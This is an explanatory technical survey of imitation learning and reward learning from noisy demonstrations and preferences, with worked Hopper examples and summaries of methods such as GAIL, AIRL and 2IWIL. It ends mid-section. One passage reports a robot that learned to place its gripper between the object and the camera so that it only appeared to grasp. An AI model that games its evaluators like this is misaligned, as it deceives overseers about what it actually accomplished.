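# Learning rewards from noisy demonstrations and preferences in imitation learning

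## What problem do noisy demonstrations and preferences pose?

Imitation learning trains a robot or software agent from examples of behaviour. The examples come from a demonstrator, which may be a person with a joystick, an existing controller, or a program that has partly learned the task. Related methods learn from preferences, which a person gives by watching two short clips and recording which one shows the better behaviour. Both approaches exist because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at every step, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write that reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be some function of its sensor readings, but it is far from clear which function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti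 and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an optimiser may exploit a badly chosen reward function in ways the designer never wanted.

Demonstrators and the people who compare clips both make mistakes. A method that treats their data as correct learns the mistakes along with the task.

### The vocabulary, on one robot

Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots. One of the simplest is Hopper, a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. The *state* describes the robot at one instant. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the learner receives 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. An *action* is three torques, one for each joint, each between −1 and 1. Each action lasts 0.008 seconds, and then the simulator produces the next state. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or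 into probabilities over actions.

The *reward* is a number for each step. While Hopper stays upright it equals

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is forward speed and $a$ the vector of torques. The run ends early if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which matters little here. A Hopper that balances on the spot for the full eight seconds earns a return of about 1,000, and one that averages two metres per second earns about 3,000. The torque penalty subtracts at most 3 points in total.

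A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments lasting one to two seconds.

In benchmark experiments, researchers hide this reward formula from the learner and supply only demonstrations or preferences. They then use the formula to compute the "true return" of the learned policy.

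### From behaviour to a policy

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. It trains a neural network on pairs of states and demonstrated actions to minimise a loss, such as the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated torque, and needs neither a reward nor a simulator. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift. A small error puts Hopper in a posture slightly outside the demonstrations, where the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound until it falls. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) found that cloning performed satisfactorily on Hopper with enough data but never exceeded 60% of expert performance on a simulated humanoid, even though the demonstrations came from a well-trained expert. When demonstrations are noisy, cloning also learns the mistakes in them, because copying a stumble lowers the loss just as copying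 a good hop does. Asking the demonstrator for the right action in the states the learner actually reaches reduces covariate shift, but Gammelli and colleagues note that such methods still depend on the quality of the demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare this with cloning, using the example of a car crossing a city. Where cloning copies a right turn at a particular junction, inverse reinforcement learning might learn a reward that favours roads with higher speed limits, which also applies on streets the expert never drove. The usual algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward and retraining the policy, so it can require a lot of computation. No amount of demonstrated behaviour can determine the reward uniquely, because a reward of zero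 everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, and many less trivial rewards fit equally well. Every method therefore needs some extra criterion for choosing among them.

Adversarial imitation avoids solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. Ho and Ermon's GAIL trains a discriminator, a classifier that separates demonstrated state-action pairs from the learner's own. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes a loop that runs the current policy and stores the resulting data, updates the discriminator, then improves the policy with the discriminator's output as reward. A common choice of reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels and treated $\log D$ as a cost, so it is easy to get the sign wrong when reading older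 papers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern code has switched.) Training succeeds when the learner visits the same state-action pairs as the demonstrator, in the same proportions. $D$ is then 0.5 everywhere and every pair earns the same reward of about 0.69, so the finished discriminator contains no usable description of the task.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward can be read out of it. Their method, AIRL, fixes its form as

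$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the current policy gives to the action and $s'$ is the next state. The policy trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which works out as $f - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. The two $h$ terms absorb a known ambiguity: adding a quantity of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to any reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. What remains in $g$ is meant to be the reward proper. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant, under deterministic dynamics, some technical conditions and a true reward that depends on the state alone. (Hopper's reward, with its charge for torque, falls just outside this.) In their experiments AIRL roughly tied with GAIL on ordinary imitation and did much better when the environment changed after training.

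Neither method was designed to surpass a poor demonstrator. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave GAIL trajectories from half-trained policies. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best demonstration in their strongest set covered a distance of about 90, while GAIL covered 26. They conclude that imitation usually fails to beat even the average demonstration. Hopper was an exception in their results, with GAIL reaching 12.6 against a best demonstration of 8.0. One possible reason is that $-\ln(1-D)$ is always positive, so an implementation that uses it rewards Hopper for every extra step it stays up, whatever the demonstrations look like.

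The remaining pattern has two steps: fit a reward model to judgements, then optimise a policy on that model. Christiano and colleagues ran both steps concurrently. The policy produced clips of its behaviour, people compared pairs of them, and a neural network learned to assign rewards whose sums predicted the people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the network's current output. This reduces the human work needed, since reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience and the human judgements covered less than 1% of it. The method also works for tasks nobody can demonstrate; Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. However, the effect of a labelling error is no longer local, because the error distorts the reward model and optimisation then steers the policy towards states that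 the distorted model overvalues.

### Kinds of noise

"Noise" covers several different faults in this literature, and they call for different remedies.

Random slips in action are the mildest kind of noise. The demonstrator knows what to do, but their hand shakes or their attention wanders. *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists fatigue, distraction and lack of skill as causes of imperfect demonstrations, and random behaviour, bias and unnecessary operations as results. Only the random behaviour counts as a slip here.

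Some datasets mix good and bad demonstrators. Bu and colleagues model such a dataset by assuming that a fraction $\alpha$ of the state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. Quality can vary widely within a dataset. The 100 synthetic Hopper demonstrations in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) have true returns from 6 to 3,441, with a mean of 939. Under the default reward, that mean is slightly less than Hopper would earn by standing still for a whole run. All 100 came from one imperfectly trained policy, so even a single demonstrator can produce data of mixed quality.

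A demonstrator can also be wrong about the goal. Suppose someone believes that Hopper should jump as high as possible, and demonstrates this skilfully. The trajectories are smooth and consistent, with no apparent errors. A learner that sees only the behaviour cannot distinguish this person from someone correctly demonstrating a different task.

Preference data has its own kinds of errors. A random label error is a mistake in recording a preference, in which the annotator misclicks or answers without looking. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person responds uniformly at random. Half of those responses are correct by chance, so on an easy pair this amounts to a 5% flip rate (the probability that a label is reversed). Simulations often use higher rates, and the experiments in *LEMUR* (2026) reverse up to 15% of the labels.

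Systematic label errors come from something the annotators share, such as a camera angle, a misleading instruction or a common misunderstanding. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the post that accompanied the 2017 paper, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators honestly judged what they could see. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues to the scene.

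### What more data can repair

Three Hopper trajectories, A, B and C, might have true returns of 3,000, 2,000 and 0. The robot hops briskly in A, hops more slowly in B and falls almost at once in C. Correct labels would put A above B, A above C and B above C.

If annotators comparing A with C each independently make a mistake with probability 0.1, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.9%. As long as the error rate is below one half, the majority of enough independent labels is almost certain to be right. A reward model gets some of the same benefit without repeated questions, because one network has to fit many similar segments and isolated errors partly cancel. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' results on Hopper, where reward learning still worked with up to around 15% of pairs labelled wrongly. However, they introduced errors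 by swapping neighbours in a ranked list, so the wrong labels fell mostly on trajectories of similar quality, where a mistake does the least harm.

Now suppose that the camera angle hides C's fall, so every annotator prefers C. Collecting five thousand labels instead of five would not correct this error, because averaging reduces only the errors that vary between labels, and this one is shared by all of them.

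Real annotators are often somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues collected six judgements per pair of Atari game clips from paid online workers, took the most common answer and dropped the ties. The resulting labels agreed with the true scores 58.6% of the time on the worst game and 88.1% on the best. If the six votes had been independent, with no "not sure" answers, 58.6% would mean that each worker was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some workers may have been clicking at random, as the researchers suspected, or the workers may have misread the game in the same way. The accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but collecting more votes would only help if the errors were random, not if the workers shared a misreading.

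Some errors in demonstrations also average out with more data, while others persist. If slips push the torque up as often and as far as down, a network trained on squared error converges on the average action in each state, which is the intended one. The clone can then outperform its demonstrator because it does not reproduce the random slips. The exception is at the torque limit, where a demonstrator who intends the maximum of 1 can only slip downwards, so the average falls below the intended torque. Averaging also fails with a mixture of demonstrators. If half apply a torque of 0.8 in a given state and half apply −0.4, the network settles on 0.2, which none of them chose, and more data from the same mixture only makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise. Similarly, additional skilled demonstrations of the wrong goal increase the learner's confidence in that goal. Correcting these faults requires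 information beyond the averaged actions, such as a ranking, a confidence score or a second source of feedback.

A single wrong label can be detectable in some cases and undetectable in others. If the correct order is A, B, C and the label on A and C is reversed, the labels say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no reward can satisfy. If the label on A and B is reversed instead, the labels are consistent with the order B, A, C, so nothing in the data indicates a mistake.

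Anyone learning from such data must decide what reward the data support when several rewards fit and the demonstrator may have erred, how far to trust each label, and what counts as success. The usual measure of success is normalised return, which rescales the true return so that one reference policy scores 0 and another scores 1. Even before rescaling, "better than the demonstrator" is ambiguous. The average of A, B and C is about 1.7, so a policy that scores 2.5 is better than the average but worse than A.

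## What can be inferred about the reward when the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour requires an assumption about how likely each mistake is. If we assumed that demonstrators never err, we would have to conclude from a single stumble in a Hopper demonstration that stumbling is as good as hopping. We could infer nothing about the reward if we assumed that demonstrators might err in any way at all. Most methods assume that demonstrators make mistakes, but that mistakes which lose more reward are rarer.

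### The noisy-rational model

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, gives that action the probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

When the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action's probability approaches 1. The same formula applies to choices between whole trajectories, with the return in place of $Q$. For two options, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

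The exponential form follows from a simple account of error in which the demonstrator misjudges the value of each option and then picks whichever seems best. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) adopted this account in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, attributing the misjudgement to limited attention and faulty observation. Kang (2026) gives the three-step derivation in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*.

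1. Let the perceived value of option $a$ be $Q_a+\varepsilon_a/\beta$. Each $\varepsilon_a$ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon\le x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$. Multiplying everything by $\beta$ leaves the ranking alone, so the demonstrator picks the largest $v_a+\varepsilon_a$, where $v_a=\beta Q_a$.
2. The density of $v_a+\varepsilon_a$ at $x$ is $e^{-(x-v_a)}\exp(-e^{-(x-v_a)})$. Each rival $b$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-v_b)})$. The product of all these terms is $e^{v_a}e^{-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})$, where $S=\sum_b e^{v_b}$.
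3. Integrating over $x$ gives the probability that $a$ wins. Substituting $u=e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $e^{v_a}\int_0^\infty e^{-Su}\,du=e^{v_a}/S$, which is the formula above.

For the Hopper trajectories A, B and C, with returns measured in thousands, the model gives these probabilities:

| Trajectory | True return | Chosen at β = 1 | Chosen at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 70.5% | 95.2% |
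| B | 2,000 | 25.9% | 4.7% |
| C | 0 | 3.5% | 0.01% |

A standard Gumbel variable has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the demonstrator misjudges each return by roughly 1,280 points at $\beta=1$ and by about 430 at $\beta=3$.

The derivation assumes that errors are independent across options, have the same scale everywhere, and are drawn anew at each choice. Momentary lapses of attention roughly fit these assumptions, but a demonstrator who always underrates brisk hopping violates the last one because the same error recurs every time.

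The same formula can also describe a demonstrator who makes no errors. Kang proves that a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for entropy (a measure of how evenly spread the choices are) acts with exactly the same probabilities as the one who makes mistakes, so records of states and actions cannot be used to tell them apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one reason to take the entropy version seriously as a model of people: someone of limited ability is unlikely to rely on a strategy that is very sensitive to mistakes.

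### Two ways to infer a reward

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the model to whole trajectories. They assumed that the return is a weighted sum $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ of a trajectory's features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. They chose the one with the most entropy, since it adds no preference that the features do not require, and it has the noisy-rational form

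$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\beta$ has disappeared into the weights. (This is the version for deterministic environments; random transitions require an approximation.) The weights that make the demonstrations most probable come from following the gradient

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

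the demonstrations' average features minus the model's. If drivers use more motorway than the current weights predict, the weight on motorway rises. Learning stops when the two averages agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held out from training, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers minimise travel time, and 77.3% for one that treated each turn as a separate noisy choice. These figures measure how well the models predict drivers' routes, not whether the predicted routes were better than the drivers' own.

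The small gap between trajectory-level and turn-level noise arises because turn-level noise depends on where routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. Trajectory-level noise gives each route a probability of one third. Turn-level noise, applied at each junction with $Q$ computed as if all later choices were perfect, gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. A learner that assumed the wrong kind of noise would mistake this effect of the road layout for a preference between routes.

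A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best fit. They start from a prior, multiply it by the noisy-rational probability of each observed action, and normalise. The prior can encode knowledge of the task, for example that most states have a reward near zero or that only a few goal states have a high one. They also showed that a learner can minimise expected loss by optimising the average reward under the resulting distribution. In their experiments, the demonstrators were programs that had stopped training just short of the optimum or that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than an earlier algorithm designed for optimal experts. Both kinds of demonstrator were fairly good, so the comparison doesn't show how the method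 performs with bad ones.

### Occasional slips and consistent faults

Suppose 100 demonstrations consist of 70 runs like A, 26 like B and 4 like C. A learner that assumes every demonstration is optimal must give all three the same return. Under the noisy-rational model with $\beta=1$, the estimated difference in return between two runs is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts. This puts A ahead of B by $\ln(70/26)\approx0.99$ and B ahead of C by $\ln(26/4)\approx1.87$, close to the true gaps of 1 and 2. Including the falls does not harm the estimate, and their rarity helps show how bad falling is.

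If another demonstrator produces 5 runs like A, 90 like B and 5 like C, the same calculation gives B an inferred reward $\ln 18\approx2.9$ higher than A or C. Brisk hopping and falling over get the same inferred reward, because this demonstrator did both equally rarely.

Repeated mistakes quickly become strong evidence for the wrong reward. Suppose a learner is choosing between the true reward and one that swaps the returns of A and B. At $\beta=1$, each time the demonstrator picks B over A, the odds shift towards the swapped reward by a factor of 2.7. One mistake hardly matters, but ten in a row shift the odds by a factor of 22,000, which would overwhelm most priors. Each mistake counts for more if the learner assumes the demonstrator is more rational, so at $\beta=3$ a single mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 20.

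In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study the usual modern form of the method, which searches for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best attainable score, including an entropy bonus. They prove that with unlimited data, this is equivalent to making the demonstrations as probable as possible. The equivalence also holds with finite data if neither the starting state nor the transitions are random. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they also show that the excess error in matching the demonstrator's trajectories shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ in earlier guarantees. By design, the learner converges to the best available imitation of the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes.

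Ziebart and colleagues aimed to match the demonstrator's average features. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that matches them gets the same average return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. In the 70–26–4 example, a learner that samples from the fitted model averages 2,620, the same as the demonstrator, while a policy that maximises the recovered reward always produces A and gets 3,000. Maximising the recovered reward can therefore improve on the demonstrator, but only by removing the random part of the errors. With the 5–90–5 demonstrator, it raises the average from 1,950 to 2,000.

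Restricting the reward can change that result. If the only feature is the true return, no weight can rank B highest. The best fit to the 5–90–5 data then has a weight of about 0.19 and predicts A, B and C with probabilities of 42%, 35% and 23%. This model fits the demonstrator's choices very poorly, but it ranks A highest. The improvement comes from the designer's choice of feature, and a flexible neural network would not be restricted in this way.

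### What behaviour leaves open

Even when the noisy-rational model is exactly right, some properties of the reward cannot be inferred. The formula contains only the product $\beta Q$, so a demonstrator with $\beta=3$ and returns of 3, 2 and 0 behaves just like one with $\beta=1$ and returns of 9, 6 and 0. Fixing either $\beta$ or the scale of the reward removes the ambiguity. For a single demonstrator, this choice does not affect which policy is best, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With several demonstrators who share one reward, the ratio between their coefficients can be measured. If one person chooses A over B with odds of 2.7 to 1 and another does so with odds of 20 to 1, the second has three times the $\beta$. Methods that weight demonstrations by quality can use such differences.

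The shaping terms that AIRL tries to separate out are a larger problem. Kang restates a result from econometrics: with the dynamics and discount factor fixed, two rewards produce the same noisy-rational policy if and only if they differ by $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. The econometricians' remedy is an anchor action, meaning one action in each state whose reward is already known. In a classic study of bus maintenance it was replacing the engine. With $\beta=1$ and the anchor's reward set to zero, the steps are short. The ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference in their $Q$ values. The value of each state then satisfies

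$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s],$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor. This has exactly one solution, and the rewards of all other actions follow from it.

Anchors suit bus engines better than robots. For Hopper, the natural anchor is zero torque, but the true reward for applying no torque is $1+v$, which is nearly all the learner is supposed to infer. AIRL instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Kang argues that it also needs deterministic dynamics, enough connection and coverage between states, and adversarial training that reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

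A constant reward fits any behaviour if the demonstrator is perfectly rational. Under the noisy-rational model with a fixed, positive $\beta$, it predicts evenly spread choices, so it no longer fits every behaviour. The 70–26–4 data are about $10^{16}$ times less probable under a constant reward than under the fitted one.

The protection depends on knowing how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what remains without that knowledge. They call the missing link a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward whatever, some planner connects the two. Among the pairs that fit a given policy are:

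- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour;
- a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for all others, with a planner that greedily maximises it;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that greedily minimises it.

The last pair is an example of a general symmetry. A demonstrator who maximises $R$ and one who minimises $-R$ do the same things. In the noisy-rational formula, flipping the signs of both $\beta$ and the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Watching the demonstrator in more environments does not help tell the two apart, because they would behave the same way there too.

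Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sensible explanation need not be the simplest. Measured by the length of the shortest program that generates them, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest that fit, and reversing both signs adds almost nothing to that length. This holds for any "reasonable" programming language, a condition they define but which still depends on judgement. They also conjecture, with qualitative support, that a realistic account of human biases is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. Removing the ambiguity requires a belief about what people want or how they err that observation alone cannot supply. They call this a normative assumption, and requiring $\beta>0$ is an example.

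Falls in Hopper demonstrations are easy to recognize as mistakes. The 5–90–5 demonstrator is harder to interpret, because they may prefer a moderate pace or may want to go faster but be unable to. The runs look the same in both cases, but only a demonstrator who wants to go faster would want a robot that produces A.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a possible heart attack. An ideal doctor treats whenever the probability of an attack exceeds a threshold, and the threshold reveals how the doctor weighs a missed attack against needless treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would act alike and their priorities would stay hidden. Laidlaw and Russell prove that uncertain cases can reveal the threshold even for a doctor who ignores some test results. The proof relies on a specific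 normative assumption, that the doctor uses the best rule available within that limitation. It also requires the learner to know which limitations are possible, and it covers only one-off, yes-or-no decisions, not continuous tasks such as controlling a robot's joints.

### Declaring how bad the demonstrators are

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the probabilistic model and ask for a number instead. For each demonstrator $k$, the user declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far that demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward that respects all the bounds:

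$$\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the normalised discounted return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes the scale that $\epsilon_k$ refers to.

Suppose the demonstrator in the Hopper example always produces B and the declared bound is 1, with returns again in thousands and ignoring that normalisation. The true reward remains a candidate because A is exactly 1 better than B, whereas maximum-entropy inference would have treated the absence of A as evidence against this reward. A reward that makes B the best and a constant reward also remain candidates. Further demonstrators can only remove candidates.

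Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their bounds are small. The second does not need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to violate some demonstrator's bound. The relevant bounds must therefore be nearly exact, so a cautious user who declares generous ones loses this guarantee. To rule out constant rewards, the method makes the extra assumption that a baseline policy is much worse than the average demonstrator, and selects the reward that best separates the two from those that satisfy the bounds.

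The main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts. Demonstrators know how to use only certain portals and otherwise take the best route on foot, so their errors come from consistent gaps in knowledge rather than random slips. The score measures how far the truly optimal policy falls short when evaluated with the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

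| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the lower half of the table, no demonstrator ever becomes good. Maximum entropy gains almost nothing from 19 more demonstrators, while the declared bounds combine what each of them knows.

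A constant reward would get the best possible score on this measure, zero, so the figures are meaningful only when considered with the selection step. The experiment also used the same declared bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, and the maximum-entropy method used $\beta = 1$ for all of them, so the results do not show how either method performs with a wrong setting.

A second test, with a small language model learning to call arithmetic tools, is less open to the first objection. It measures how often the learned scoring function prefers a correct answer to a nearly correct one. A constant function would score 0.5. Functions learned with the declared bounds averaged 0.702, and those learned with maximum entropy averaged 0.323. When the bounds are unknown, as they often are in practice, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching validation performance.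 This requires an independent way to measure performance.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and is not exploring, but a person using an unfamiliar controller explores and changes their policy as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed policy with two models of a demonstrator who improves, and prove what an observer can infer about the reward under each.

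The weaker model assumes only "no regret", meaning that the learner's average shortfall per step tends to zero. When there is a single repeated choice, the observer can identify good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is best. For rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. In general, the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward. A learner who picks the same action every time has no regret if that action is the only one with any reward, but also if all actions are equally good, so the observer can never tell these two cases apart.

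The stronger model has the learner choose noisy-rationally according to a current estimate of the rewards, with the estimate converging to the truth. The observer counts how often each action occurs and inverts the formula:

$$\hat R(a)=\frac1\beta\Big(\log p(a)-\frac1m\sum_{b}\log p(b)\Big)+\frac{\sigma}{m},$$

where $p(a)$ is the observed frequency, $m$ the number of actions and $\sigma$ the known sum of all the rewards. With frequencies of 70%, 26% and 4%, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=5$, this gives 2.95, 1.96 and 0.09, against true values of 3, 2 and 0. Early exploration flattens the frequencies and makes the options look more alike than they are, but its share of the record shrinks over time. If the learner's accumulated error grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error per step goes to zero. A similar result holds for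 tasks with many states, where the observer recovers $Q$ values and gives less weight to rarely visited states.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more about the reward than a perfect one, whose behaviour shows only which action is best. If the demonstrator makes worse mistakes less often, the frequency of each mistake also shows how much worse that action is. This inference depends on that pattern holding and on knowing $\beta$ and the normalisation in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people fit the model imperfectly, because choosing with exactly these probabilities would require estimating every action's value perfectly.

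## How can good demonstrations be told from bad ones?

Under the noisy-rational model, frequent behaviour counts as good. This goes wrong when poor demonstrators supply most of the data. An alternative is to find the better demonstrations and imitate only those. Since the demonstrations aren't labelled by quality, every method needs either extra information about quality or an assumption in its place.

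Most of these methods start from the mixture described earlier, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of pairs $x=(s,a)$ in the whole dataset. The *confidence* $r(x)$ is the probability that pair $x$ came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, the optimal policy's own distribution is

$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\,p(x).$$

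Anyone who knew $r$ could therefore weight each pair by $r/\alpha$ and run an ordinary imitation algorithm. With $\alpha=1/3$, a pair with confidence 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and a pair with confidence 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3. Confidence can vary within a single run. Good and bad Hopper policies may push off the ground in the same way, so the push has a confidence of about one third, while a torque that only a toppling robot applies has a confidence near zero.

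### Confidence scores on a fifth of the data

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) assume that someone can supply confidence scores for a small part of the data. They argue that judging is easier than demonstrating, since basketball fans can rate moves they can't perform. They propose two methods based on GAIL.

2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) predicts the missing scores before it imitates anything. A classifier with output $g(x)$ and loss $\ell$ would normally learn from a scored pair by minimising $r\,\ell(g)+(1-r)\,\ell(-g)$. This is the same as

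$$r\,[\ell(g)-\ell(-g)]+\ell(-g),$$

and the last term contains no score. The classifier can therefore average that term over the unscored pairs too, which makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. The full procedure is:

1. Estimate $\alpha$ as the mean of the known scores.
2. Train the classifier and use it to score the remaining pairs.
3. Run GAIL, weighting each demonstrated pair by $r/\alpha$ when training the discriminator.

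Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the last step. IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstrations and confidence) avoids this by leaving the demonstrations unweighted and adding bad data to the learner's side. It trains the discriminator to separate the dataset from the mixture $\alpha p_\pi+(1-\alpha)p_{\text{non}}$, where $p_\pi$ is the learner's distribution and $p_{\text{non}}$ is that of the bad pairs. It approximates $p_{\text{non}}$ with the scored pairs, each weighted by $1-r$. If the mixture exactly matches the dataset's distribution, $p_\pi$ equals $p_{\text{opt}}$.

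If $\alpha$ is small, the learner contributes little to this mixture, so its reward barely varies and it learns slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore raised the learner's share to 0.7, although the true $\alpha$ in their data was about one third. Matching $0.7p_\pi+0.3p_{\text{non}}$ to the dataset then gives $p_\pi\approx0.48p_{\text{opt}}+0.52p_{\text{non}}$, so even a perfectly trained learner would produce bad pairs about half the time. They still report near-optimal policies on four of their five tasks, which the modified objective does not explain.

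The datasets used to test 2IWIL and IC-GAIL came in equal parts from one optimal policy and two half-trained ones, and 20% of the pairs in each were scored. The datasets were small, with 600 pairs and 120 scores listed for Ant, a four-legged walker, and only 20 pairs and 4 scores for Hopper. Returns were normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 1. Both methods finished far above plain GAIL. They also beat a version of GAIL that used only the scored pairs, correctly weighted, which reached about 0.2 on the two-legged Walker2d and at least 0.4 elsewhere. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but ended higher.

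These scores all came from a classifier that Wu and colleagues had trained on the demonstrations beforehand, not from people, so they approximated the probability that the theory calls for. Adding Gaussian noise to the scores on Ant did little harm, but such independent errors average out, whereas systematic errors may not. If a strict labeller halves every score, 2IWIL's weights stay the same because the estimate of $\alpha$ halves as well. IC-GAIL lacks this protection, because halving $r$ inflates $1-r$. A labeller who gives 0.8 to competent but suboptimal behaviour would mislead both methods.

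### Weights that must agree with a ranking

Rankings are easier to give than confidence scores because the annotator only has to say which trajectory is better, not by how much. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses rankings of a few trajectories to learn a weight $w_i$ for every demonstrated state-action pair. Its method, CAIL, imitates the weighted data in an inner loop and corrects the weights in an outer loop.

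The inner loop is AIRL. Its discriminator contains a reward, so summing that reward along a trajectory gives a predicted return. The outer loop compares the predicted returns with the ranking. For each ranked pair of trajectories, the loss is essentially

$$\max\big(0,\;\hat R(\text{worse})-\hat R(\text{better})\big).$$

If an annotator ranks the fast Hopper run A above the fall C, but the current reward predicts a return of 1 for A and 2 for C, the loss is 1.

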